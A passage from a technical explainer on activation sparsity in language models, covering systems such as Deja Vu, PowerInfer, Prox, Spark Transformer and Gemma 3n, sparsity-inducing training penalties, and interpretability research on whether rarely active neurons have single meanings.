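If we ignore normalisation, a neuron with key k has a pre-activation of k · x before this addition and k · x + k · F(x) after it. The addition usually won't change the sign of a pre-activation far from zero, but it may change the sign of one close to zero. Mistakes about these neurons do little harm because their outputs are small either way.

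The predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones. These percentages are hard to judge because, if 95% of neurons are inactive, a predictor that called every neuron inactive would be 95% accurate. The effect on the model is better evidence. Using the predictors to skip 85% of the MLP neurons in OPT-175B, with attention left intact, raised perplexity on web text only from 7.72 to 7.74 and barely changed scores on seven tasks.

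Liu, Wang and colleagues also had to write their own GPU code. A GPU fetches memory in blocks, typically of 128 bytes, so Deja Vu stores each neuron's weights next to one another. It multiplies the selected weights as it reads them, because copying them into a smaller matrix first would triple the memory traffic. With this code, a sparse MLP layer was faster than a full one even when up to 80% of its neurons were in use.

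The abstract of *Deja Vu* reports that the system cut OPT-175B's latency by more than a factor of two compared with FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised software at the time. The detailed results show a speed-up of 1.8 to 2 times when the system handled one request at a time and skipped about 75% of the model. Average accuracy began to fall when it skipped more. The speed-up over a widely used Hugging Face library was larger, at 4.8 to 6 times, but much of that was because the library was slow. In BLOOM, a model that uses GELU, the researchers skipped only 30% of the MLP neurons.

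### PowerInfer: keeping busy neurons on the GPU

Deja Vu works well only if the GPUs can hold the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB, while a high-end consumer card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB. The remaining weights have to stay in the computer's main memory, and moving them to the GPU is slow.

Song, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *PowerInfer*, addressed this by dividing each layer's neurons between the GPU and the CPU. They first counted how often each neuron was active over about a million tokens from Wikipedia. In an MLP layer of OPT-30B, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of activations. Activity was more evenly spread in gated models, where 80% of activations came from 43% of the neurons in a ReLU version of LLaMA2-70B and 69% in the SwiGLU version. The busiest fifth of the neurons overlapped by over 90% between different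 kinds of task.

PowerInfer keeps the most often active neurons on the GPU and the others in main memory. For each token, predictors like those of Deja Vu predict which neurons in both groups will be active. The GPU and the CPU then compute their own active neurons at the same time, and the GPU adds up the results. The CPU is slower at arithmetic, but for small batches, computing its neurons there can take less time than sending their weights to the GPU.

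The predictors take up memory. For OPT-175B, fixed-size predictors would need about 27 GB, more than the graphics card has. Song, Mi and colleagues therefore made them smaller in layers where few neurons are active or where a few neurons account for most of the activity. This reduced them to about 7% of the model's size, and they took less than 10% of the running time.

On a computer with an RTX 4090, PowerInfer generated text 7.2 times as fast on average as llama.cpp, a popular program that assigns whole layers to either the GPU or the CPU. The largest gain was 11.7 times, for a version of Falcon-40B with ReLU. Song, Mi and colleagues added the parts of the system one by one to see where this gain came from:

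| Falcon-40B with | Speed compared with llama.cpp |
|---|---|
| Inactive neurons skipped, whole layers on GPU or CPU | 3.3 times |
| Each layer's neurons split at random between GPU and CPU | 7.8 times |
| Busy neurons placed on the GPU | 11.7 times |

Skipping neurons alone thus made the model about three times as fast, and the rest of the speedup came from using the GPU better. The speedup also depends on sparse activations. For two SwiGLU models, PowerInfer was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as llama.cpp.

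A smaller model would also run faster, so Song, Mi and colleagues compared one with a larger model that skips inactive neurons. PowerInfer reduced the time per token of Bamboo-7B, a model in which 90% of the MLP activations are zero, from 18.5 to 11.9 ms and barely changed its average score. Qwen1.5-4B took 10.8 ms per token, but its average score was 52.2%, compared with 65.7% for Bamboo. Differences in training may explain part of that gap.

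Generation time also varied slightly with the text. In Bamboo, sparsity ranged from 80% to 86%, and tokens that needed more neurons took about 10% longer than average. Input-dependent skipping can leak information about the text a model is processing.

### Choosing neurons in gated models without training

In gated models with SiLU or GELU, a system has to decide which non-zero values to ignore. A trained predictor can do this, but each model needs its own. Several newer methods avoid training by comparing values from the model's computation with a cut-off. They set the cut-off in advance by running the model on sample text and finding the level below which the desired share of values falls.

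The difficulty is that a neuron's gate and its second reading each require one of the layer's three equally large weight matrices. By the time the model knows a neuron's exact value, it has already done two thirds of the layer's work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, compare three ways around this problem:

| Method | Computes in full | Skips |
|---|---|---|
| CATS (2024) | All gates | Second readings and outputs of neurons with small gates |
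| COUNTDOWN (2025) | All second readings | Gates and outputs of neurons with small second readings |
| TEAL (2025) | Neither | Small numbers in the layer's input, then neurons with small values |

CATS and COUNTDOWN always compute one of the layer's three matrices in full. If they skip a share k of the neurons, they save only 2k/3 of the layer's work, so a saving of 60% requires skipping 90% of the neurons. TEAL saves work in all three matrices. When it treats a number in the input as zero, the model can skip the weights that would multiply it, but this distorts the neurons' values. TEAL then drops the smallest of these distorted values and passes on the rest, so the errors from the two steps build up.

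Liu, Chen and colleagues first tested what would happen if a system knew every neuron's exact value in advance. Skipping the 70% of neurons with the smallest values raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. Their method, Prox, approximates this ideal in two steps:

1. Estimate every neuron's value, using only the larger numbers in the input and a compressed copy of the gate and second-reading matrices with 4 bits per weight.
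2. Select the neurons with the largest estimates and compute them exactly, using the original weights.

The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they mostly identify the right neurons. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, about 82% of the neurons that Prox selected were also among those with the largest exact values. But the estimates are not good enough to replace the exact values. When the researchers skipped the second step and used the estimates directly, Qwen3-8B's average score at 70% sparsity fell from 68.6 to 44.3.

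Estimation also takes time. Liu, Chen and colleagues count the compressed version of a matrix as costing a third as much as the original. If s₁ is the share of the input that Prox ignores in the first step and s₂ is the share of neurons that it skips in the second, then

share of work saved = s₂ − (2/9)(1 − s₁)

For example, ignoring 55% of the input and skipping 70% of the neurons saves 60% of the layer's work.

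The table gives the average score on six benchmarks across ten models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from each model's results. Without skipping neurons, the average is 71.6.

| MLP work saved | CATS | COUNTDOWN | TEAL | Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| 70% | not possible | not possible | 57.4 | 65.2 |

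CATS and COUNTDOWN do badly at 60% partly because they keep only one neuron in ten. But both skip the same number of neurons, so the large difference between their results must come from how they choose which ones to skip. Without training, the second reading is clearly a better guide to that choice than the gate.

Training can reverse this. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) reports that the gate became the better guide after LLaMA models were trained to select neurons by their gates. After about 30 billion tokens of this training, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could skip 75% to 85% of their MLP neurons on every token, with average accuracy 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points below the original models. They still compute every gate, so they avoid roughly 50% to 57% of the MLP layer's work.

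Liu, Chen and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia A6000 GPU with one request at a time. Prox made generation 1.51 to 1.99 times as fast when it saved 60% to 70% of the MLP work. TEAL was about equally fast at 70%, but much less accurate. Prox needs about 12% more memory for weights because it stores the compressed copies alongside the originals.

### How much faster a model can get

Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that skipping MLP activations can speed up current models by only about 1.3 to 1.5 times before their performance suffers. They contrast this with a speedup of around 4 times from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

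Prox's 1.99 times looks like a counterexample, but it comes at a higher cost in accuracy than Szatkowski and colleagues would accept. If MLP layers take a share f of the generation time and a method removes a share s of their work, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f × s)

The last column of the next table applies this formula with f = 0.7, a value chosen for illustration.

| MLP work saved | Share of original score that Prox keeps | Speed-up by the formula |
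|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 98% | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 96% | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 91% | 2.0 times |

The average speedup is about 1.4 times if a model must keep at least 99% of its original accuracy, which is the threshold used to define critical sparsity. This speedup is within the estimated range. Users who accept a larger loss of accuracy can generate text faster, but a smaller model might then serve them just as well.

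Individual models can differ greatly from the average. Gemma 3 12B scored 77.5 with 60% of its MLP work removed, compared with 77.9 for the full model, so it could exceed the estimate with almost no loss in score. But Qwen3-4B dropped from 71.1 to 58.7 with 70% removed. The estimate also applies to models that weren't trained to be sparse, and ReLU models such as OPT can skip far more.

Compressing weights also reduces how much data must be read from memory. Weights stored at 4 bits take up a quarter of the memory they need at 16 bits, regardless of which neurons are active. Compression and skipping neurons are compatible, at least in terms of accuracy. Deja Vu kept OPT-175B's accuracy with 4-bit weights while skipping 75% of the model. Prox had the lowest perplexity of the four methods in the table at all four compression settings tested. Getting the full speed benefit of both requires specialised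 GPU code, which Liu, Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

### Many requests at once

Companies that serve many users usually process requests in batches, so that each weight they read from memory serves several requests. A system can then avoid reading a neuron's weights only if no token in the batch needs that neuron. If every neuron is active on a share a of tokens, and the tokens are independent, a batch of B tokens needs a share of

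1 − (1 − a)ᴮ

of the layer's neurons. With 5% of neurons active on each token, the share grows quickly:

| Tokens in the batch | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 64 | 96% |

At a batch size of 32, a perfect predictor could therefore skip reading at most 19% of the weights. Long prompts cause the same problem because their tokens together activate nearly all neurons. PowerInfer skips no neurons while processing such prompts.

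The calculation somewhat overestimates how many neurons a batch needs, because some neurons are active much more often than others. Suppose that 2.5% of neurons are always active and the rest share the remaining activity equally. The average token still activates 5% of the neurons, but a batch of 32 tokens now needs only about 57% of them, because the tokens have more active neurons in common.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the number of neurons in use did not grow in proportion to the batch size, and took this as a sign that a few neurons are used very often. This is weak evidence, because the number could not grow proportionally even if all neurons were equally busy: at a batch size of 32, 5% would become 160%. PowerInfer's direct counts are much stronger evidence. PowerInfer still ran Falcon-40B 4.4 times as fast as llama.cpp at a batch size of 32, but llama.cpp does much of the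 work on a slow CPU.

Tokens in the same text also share more active neurons than independent tokens would. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that ReLU models reuse a significant portion of their already active neurons as they generate successive tokens, so a model takes many tokens to use all of its neurons. They call this aggregated sparsity. It is useful in speculative decoding, where the large model checks several successive tokens at once. If the tokens were independent, checking five of them at an activation ratio of 5% would require about 23% of the neurons, and reuse lowers that figure. Reuse helps less when a server batches unrelated requests from different users.

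Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, measured how many neurons a batch needs as it grows. In OPT-66B, the early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because a single token activates under 1% of their neurons. Later layers needed a growing share as the batch grew. LLaMA-2-7B models converted to ReLU lost their sparsity quickly and lacked OPT's reliably sparse early layers. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning is not enough to produce the stable patterns that OPT gained from long training with ReLU.

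They also simulated a batch of 10,000 samples and reported that activity in OPT's early layers approached that of a dense model. They concluded that the inactive neurons there are not dead. This is hard to reconcile with the many dead neurons that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT-66B over 20 million tokens. The two groups may have studied different layers or models, but Voita and colleagues' much larger sample is stronger evidence about whether neurons are dead.

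For large batches, Shrestha and colleagues recommend skipping attention heads instead of MLP neurons. To generate a token for a request, an attention layer reads stored information about all the earlier tokens in that request. Requests cannot share this information, so the amount read grows with the batch size, and skipping a head for one request saves time even if other requests need that head. In a test on OPT-66B with a batch of 64, running only half the attention heads saved about 1.4 ms, while skipping MLP neurons under similar conditions saved about 0.2 ms. Both figures account for the time spent on prediction.

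| Model | Attention heads in use | Largest gain in throughput | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 30% | 2.2 times | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50% | 1.85 times | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 1.51 times | 72.4% | 71.2% |

The OPT model also skipped MLP neurons, while the LLaMA models used all of theirs. The loss of accuracy, which Shrestha and colleagues describe as negligible, was uneven. LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 41.8% to 35.6%, and its score on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 62.8% to 55.2%.

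## Models trained to use few neurons

Training a model to be sparse from the start avoids much of the guesswork in choosing which neurons to skip after training. In *Spark Transformer*, Chong You, Kan Wu and colleagues at Google limit every token to about 8% of the neurons in each MLP layer. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia penalise every activation instead of setting a limit, so the number of active neurons varies from token to token.

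### A cut-off without sorting

The 2022 experiments with T5 had already shown that a top-k rule can restrict a model to a few neurons with little loss of accuracy. But finding the largest 8% of 13,824 values is slow on chips designed for multiplying matrices. Sorting d values takes many rounds of comparisons, and the work grows in proportion to d log d. The approximate top-k operation in Google's JAX software made training more than ten times slower, even when it had to find only half of the largest values.

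Spark estimates the cut-off instead. For each token, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the layer's d pre-activations and sets

θ = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/d)

Here k is the desired number of active neurons, and Q(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For 8% active neurons, Q(0.92) is about 1.41, so if the pre-activations are normally distributed, about 8% of them lie more than 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. Computing the mean and standard deviation requires only sums, which take about 2d operations.

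The rule then subtracts θ from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero. This is a shifted ReLU whose cut-off changes with each token. With a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the cut-off is about 2.3, so a pre-activation of 3 becomes 0.7 and one of 2 becomes zero. Subtracting θ makes the output rise smoothly from zero as the pre-activation crosses the cut-off. If the rule kept the original value, the output would jump from 0 to 2.3, which could disturb training.

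Random initial weights make the pre-activations Gaussian, but training could change that. The Google researchers proved a limit on the error for Gaussian values, but it is loose. For a layer of this size, it guarantees with 95% probability only that at most about 32% of the neurons are active. However, the researchers measured a share that stayed close to 8% until the end of training.

### Using part of each neuron as the predictor

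A cut-off alone does not save much work if the layer has to compute every pre-activation in full. Deja Vu and similar systems add a separate predictor after training. Spark uses some of the MLP layer's own weights. It splits the token's vector of 2,304 numbers into x₁, the first 1,024, and x₂, the other 1,280. The layer's output is

f(x) = Σᵢ GELU(max(0, gᵢ · x₁ − θ)) (uᵢ · x₂) vᵢ

The layer first computes gᵢ · x₁ for every neuron and applies the cut-off. It then needs uᵢ and vᵢ only for the neurons that remain. Each neuron has 1,024 weights in gᵢ, 1,280 in uᵢ and 2,304 in vᵢ, so the average number of weights the layer uses per neuron is

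1,024 + 0.08 × (1,280 + 2,304) ≈ 1,311

That is 28% of the neuron's 4,608 weights. Most of these are used in the first step, so the layer would still use 22% of its weights even if no neurons were active.

In an ordinary gated MLP, gᵢ and uᵢ both depend on the whole vector. Splitting the vector gives each neuron fewer weights, so a layer with the same total number of weights can have 13,824 neurons instead of 9,216. Because the model trains with this split from the first step, it can learn to put information that predicts which neurons will be useful into x₁. A gated model already trained without the split has not learned to do this, so the design is hard to add by fine-tuning.

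The predictor also improved quality, which surprised the Google researchers. They compared Spark with a version of Gemma 2 that applies the cut-off to ordinary gates and attention scores. That version had a noticeably higher training loss, and the gap from the original Gemma 2 grew as training continued. Part of the benefit may come from using more neurons, since 8% of Spark's wider layer is 1,106 neurons and 8% of the ordinary gated layer is 737.

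### Quality and speed of Spark

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Spark model with the same data and procedure as Google's Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The Spark model's quality on standard benchmarks was 0.9% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. In runs one-sixth as long, switching Gemma 2 to ReLU or adding a plain top-k rule reduced quality much more, while squared ReLU did not save enough computation.

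They also varied the number of active neurons over the first 25,000 steps. Training loss was about the same with 5% to 10% of neurons active but worse with 3%.

With a context of about 8,000 tokens, Spark needs 2.5 times fewer operations per token than Gemma 2. Some of this saving comes from attention, where a similar cut-off lets each token attend to at most 256 others. On a four-core CPU with a 4,096-token prompt, generating a token took 86 ms instead of 141 ms, and processing the prompt took 15 ms per token instead of 28 ms. Generation was 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU and 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on an Nvidia T4 GPU. MLP sparsity contributed most with short prompts, and attention sparsity with long ones.

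Sparsity helps with prompts even though processing tokens in batches leaves fewer neurons that every token can skip. The CPU processed the prompt in chunks of 64 tokens, which together probably need nearly all of a layer's neurons, so it reads almost all the weights. But it still skips the arithmetic for each token's inactive neurons, which helps because arithmetic limits Gemma 2's speed on a CPU in chunks of more than about eight tokens. Spark gained least at small chunk sizes above one. Going from one token to two barely increased the number of tokens processed per second, because the two tokens shared few neurons and the CPU had to read almost twice as many weights.

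### What Gemma 3n adopted

Google released Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and other devices, in 2025. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page lists activation sparsity among the model's new features, and a later version of the page identifies the method as Spark's statistical top-k. According to Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, the next generation of Gemini Nano, the model built into Google's apps and devices, uses the same architecture as Gemma 3n.

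Gemma 3n uses activation sparsity only in its first 10 layers. In the larger version, which has 35 layers, sparsity is set to 95% in those 10 and to zero in the rest, according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* page. The smaller version, which has 30 layers, has the same setting in its first 10, according to the documentation's *Gemma3n E2B* page. In the larger version, about 820 of the 16,384 neurons in each sparse layer are therefore active, but about 73% of neurons are active on average across all layers.

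Gemma 3n's configuration has no setting for splitting the token's vector or for Spark's limit on attention, so the model seems to have adopted the cut-off without the built-in predictor. If its gates read the whole vector, as in an ordinary gated MLP, skipping every inactive neuron would save 63% of the MLP work in the ten sparse layers but only 18% across all layers. Making the early layers sparse is consistent with OPT, whose early layers were the sparsest.

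### How much sparsity is worth having

A sparse model can have more parameters than a dense one for the same amount of computation per token. Wang, Ma and colleagues looked for the best trade-off in *Q-Sparse*. They trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters, applying a top-k rule to the input of every weight matrix, including those in attention. During training, the numbers that the rule drops still receive gradients as if the model had kept them. The researchers fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and sparsity S to

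L(N, S) = E + A(S)/N^α, where A(S) = B + C exp(β/(1 − S))

Sparsity raises A(S), which increases the loss, while extra parameters reduce it. Because B is very small, the sparsity that minimizes the loss for a fixed number of active parameters, N × (1 − S), is close to 1 − β/α. The published constants, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, are rounded and give an optimum of 50%. Wang, Ma and colleagues report 45.58%, at which a model has 1.84 times as many parameters as it uses per token.

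At this optimum, by the fitted law, the sparse model needs only about 14% fewer active parameters than a dense model with the same loss, but about 58% more parameters in total. The optimum is far below Spark's 92%, but the two figures measure different things because Q-Sparse also removes numbers from the token's vector. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tolerate less sparsity in that vector than in the neurons' final values.

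### A penalty on every activation

Cetin and colleagues make fewer changes to the standard model. They use ReLU in the gates and add an L1 penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (1/L) Σₗ (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ |hₗ[m, n]|

Here hₗ[m, n] is the value of neuron n in layer l on token m, after multiplying the gate by the second reading. L is the number of layers, M the number of tokens in the batch and N the number of neurons per layer. The penalty is λ times the average absolute activation. Training will tend to shrink an activation unless it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty.

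Cetin and colleagues recommend a strength of λ = 0.00002, which in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to 29 of 5,632, or 0.5%. They describe the starting sparsity as more than 20%, a large understatement, since 911 active neurons corresponds to about 84% sparsity.

Mean accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, but the loss on held-out text shows a clearer cost, equivalent to about 4% higher perplexity.

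The recommended penalty strength is close to the point where accuracy starts to fall. At λ = 0.00003, mean accuracy dropped to 44.8%. In a version without gates, it fell from 46.5% at the recommended strength to 44.7% at 0.00003. These figures appear inconsistent with the main text's statement that accuracy essentially did not drop up to 0.00003. At λ = 0.0001, the strongest penalty tested, the average token activated less than one neuron per layer.

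### Why scattered zeros are slow on a GPU

GPUs cannot easily turn 99.5% sparsity into a large speed-up, because much of their speed comes from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, called tiles, at once. A tile takes the same time whether one of its values is non-zero or all of them are. At this sparsity, a tile covering 128 tokens and 256 neurons would contain about 160 active values, so the GPU would almost never have an empty tile to skip.

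To skip individual zeros, a program needs a list of the neurons that are active on each token. The established ELLPACK format stores the non-zero values at the start of each row, together with their positions. Packing a row this way requires all of its values, but a GPU computes the tiles of a row separately and in parallel. The GPU would have to write the results to memory and read them back to pack them, which can take as much time as sparsity saves.

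Cetin and colleagues therefore pack each tile separately, in a format they call TwELL. An MLP layer then runs in two steps:

1. The GPU computes all the gates. As it finishes each tile, it writes a short list of the active neurons and their gate values for every token.
2. A second program goes through each token's lists. For every active neuron, it computes the second reading, multiplies it by the gate and adds the neuron's contribution to the layer's output.

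At the recommended penalty, each list covers 256 neurons and has room for 31 active ones, but holds just over one on average. Cetin and colleagues estimate the chance of overflow at around 10⁻³⁴, but this seems to assume that activity is spread evenly. Some tokens activate several hundred neurons in a layer. With 500 active neurons, a token's lists would hold 23 each on average, and a few could well overflow.

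Training needs a different format because it has to store activations until it calculates the gradients. This format uses a packed list for each token with up to 128 active neurons in a layer and a full row for every other token. This saves memory without making every list long enough to fit the most active token.

### Results up to 2 billion parameters

The table compares models trained with the recommended penalty to ordinary ReLU models of the same size. Changes in speed, energy and memory are relative to the ordinary models, on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

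| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse | Inference speed | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

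The sparse 2-billion-parameter model used more memory because it processed more sequences at once during training. This larger batch probably explains part of the jump in training speed.

Inference here means processing large batches of input text, where arithmetic limits the GPU's speed. Most earlier GPU programs for activation sparsity save time by reading fewer weights, which helps mainly when a model handles one or a few tokens at a time.

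The speedups are much smaller than the number of skipped operations would suggest. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second readings and outputs of MLP neurons account for about 40% of the arithmetic. Removing them without overhead would make the model about 1.7 times as fast, but the actual speedup was only 1.19 times. The sparse programs are much less efficient per operation than dense multiplication, so they are faster only when sparsity is extreme. They slowed down the ReLU model trained without a sparsity penalty, even though 84% of its neurons were at zero. A model with 108 active neurons per layer, or 98% sparsity, ran only 1.9% faster than the ordinary one.

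A smaller dense model would also be faster. Interpolating between the dense models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters suggests that one as fast as the sparse 2-billion-parameter model would score about 47.3%. The sparse model scored 48.8%, so sparsity was the better way to gain speed in this comparison, though each result comes from a single training run.

Cheaper hardware may benefit more from sparsity. Training sped up more on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 than on the H100. Dense multiplication takes about twice as long on the RTX card, while some sparse operations run faster because the card has more of the processors that carry them out.

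### Which tokens use many neurons

Cetin and colleagues counted active neurons in the sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model over about a million tokens, leaving out rare tokens. The tokens with the fewest active neurons included parts of web addresses, such as "doi", "nlm" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text that follows these tokens is easy to predict. The tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring", which carry more information about the subject of a passage.

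The number of active neurons also depended on a token's position, starting high for the first few tokens of a text and falling steeply after them. Early tokens have little or no preceding text to help the model predict what comes next.

Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its computation on informative tokens and on positions with little context. This is plausible because further activations add to the penalty even when they can hardly improve the prediction, such as when the model is already nearly certain that "doesn" will continue with an apostrophe. However, the examples are the extremes of a long list, so comparing the number of active neurons with the prediction loss on every token would test the explanation more directly.

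The number of active neurons was lowest in the first two of the 28 layers and peaked at around the sixth. In most layers, the most active token used over ten times as many neurons as the average token.

### A fixed budget or a varying one

Spark uses about 1,100 neurons per layer on every token, so the compute needed to run the model is predictable, and designers can choose the sparsity before training. The L1 penalty discourages activation without fixing the number of active neurons, so finding the right strength takes several training runs. Software must also handle occasional tokens that activate hundreds of neurons. However, the L1 penalty lets the model use more neurons where they help most.

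This flexibility may explain why the penalised model has only 0.5% of its neurons active, compared with Spark's 8%, but the results don't establish that. Spark's loss rose when only 3% of its neurons were active, while the penalised model kept its accuracy with 0.5% active. But loss and accuracy are different measures of quality, and the penalised model's loss rose as well. In tests on finished models, flexibility helped in Luo and colleagues' comparison but made little difference in Szatkowski and colleagues'. Isolating its effect would require training models with and without this flexibility on the same data, with the same average number of active neurons.

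Training length is another major difference. Spark was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 50 times the 42 billion used for the largest penalised model. A model trained for that long might have learned enough to need more than a few dozen neurons per layer. But Luo and colleagues found that ReLU models became sparser with more data, so longer training could instead reduce the number needed.

For both methods, the published experiments use models of at most about 2 billion parameters. Cetin and colleagues enlarged their models only by adding layers, from 8 to 38, without changing their width. As the models grew, the number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 to 24, but the average total per token across all layers rose from about 310 to 910. This trend therefore provides little evidence about wider layers, which larger models usually have.

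## Whether a rarely active neuron has a single meaning

In the model that Cetin and colleagues trained with an activation penalty, an average token activates only 29 neurons in a layer, so explaining what the layer does to that token means accounting for 29 contributions instead of thousands. Each contribution might also be easier to explain. A neuron active on half of all tokens probably doesn't stand for anything specific, but one active on a few tokens in a thousand might, like the OPT neurons that detect a single word.

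Sparsity necessarily leaves fewer neurons to explain, but whether it makes each neuron clearer is an empirical question. Experiments so far suggest that it can help a good deal, but that a rarely active neuron may still have more than one meaning.

### Ten features in one neuron

Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a property of the text that a model represents, such as being in Korean. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

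How often a neuron is active does not reveal how many features it responds to. Suppose ten unrelated features each occur on 0.1% of tokens, independently of each other. A neuron that responds to all ten is active on

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

of tokens, the same as a neuron that responds to one feature found on 1% of tokens.

Sharing a neuron in this way causes little interference, because only one of the ten features is present on over 99% of the tokens that activate the neuron. If each feature also activates other neurons, the combination of active neurons shows which one is present. With three neurons, for example, citations could activate the first and second, dialogue the first and third, and Korean the second and third. A layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons.

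The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, a rarely active neuron may still have several meanings, because rare features can share a neuron with little interference. Two independent features that each occur on 30% of tokens would occur together on 9% of them, but if each occurred on 1%, they would occur together on only 0.01%.

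### Softmax linear units

If the trouble is that features spread over several neurons, a designer could try to discourage spreading. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this at Anthropic with a new activation function, SoLU. It multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax, a positive share that grows exponentially with the pre-activation. The shares in a layer add up to 1:

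SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ × exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With SoLU, a neuron that is much stronger than the rest keeps nearly all of its value, while neurons of equal strength each keep only a fraction of theirs. Weak activations become very small but not exactly zero.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

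The repair has an awkward side effect, which a layer of four neurons can illustrate (leaving out LayerNorm's learned scaling):

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the active neurons in the bottom row are only a tenth as strong as the one in the top row, so someone inspecting the layer might ignore them. LayerNorm then brings them back to more than half the strength of the top-row neuron. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible and still affect the output.

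To test whether SoLU made neurons clearer, the researchers compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, using 60 neurons from each model. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to look for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

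In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, which has 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons of each kind, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The result for a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU was about halfway between those for ordinary and SoLU models, so the competition between neurons accounts for only part of the gain.

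The clear neurons included one for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and one for numbers used to count people. Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with neurons in early layers before they had SoLU models.

"Softmax Linear Units" also reports a check for hidden features, in which one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The author knew which examples were which, so this evidence is informal, but it fits the idea that LayerNorm lets shared features back in. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that it could create a false sense of having understood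 every feature.

In a note added later, they became more pessimistic about the ratings. Passages that activate a neuron strongly show only what it responds to when it is strongly active, and a design that favours large activations may give those a single meaning while leaving weaker ones mixed. One rater, who was less willing to ignore small activations, approved only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, compared with about 40% for the other two.

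### Several meanings without superposition

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since a feature cannot be a combination of neurons if no two are ever active together, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a layer of one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is

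¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. From this argument and their experiments, they conclude that changing the architecture cannot produce a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning.

This example depends on having too few neurons, though. With three neurons and at most one active at a time, each neuron could respond to one feature, and all three being off would indicate the fourth, so the loss would be zero. Language has far more than four features, so any real model is likely to have too few neurons, but the shortage should be less severe in a wider layer.

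### Eight neurons out of 8,192

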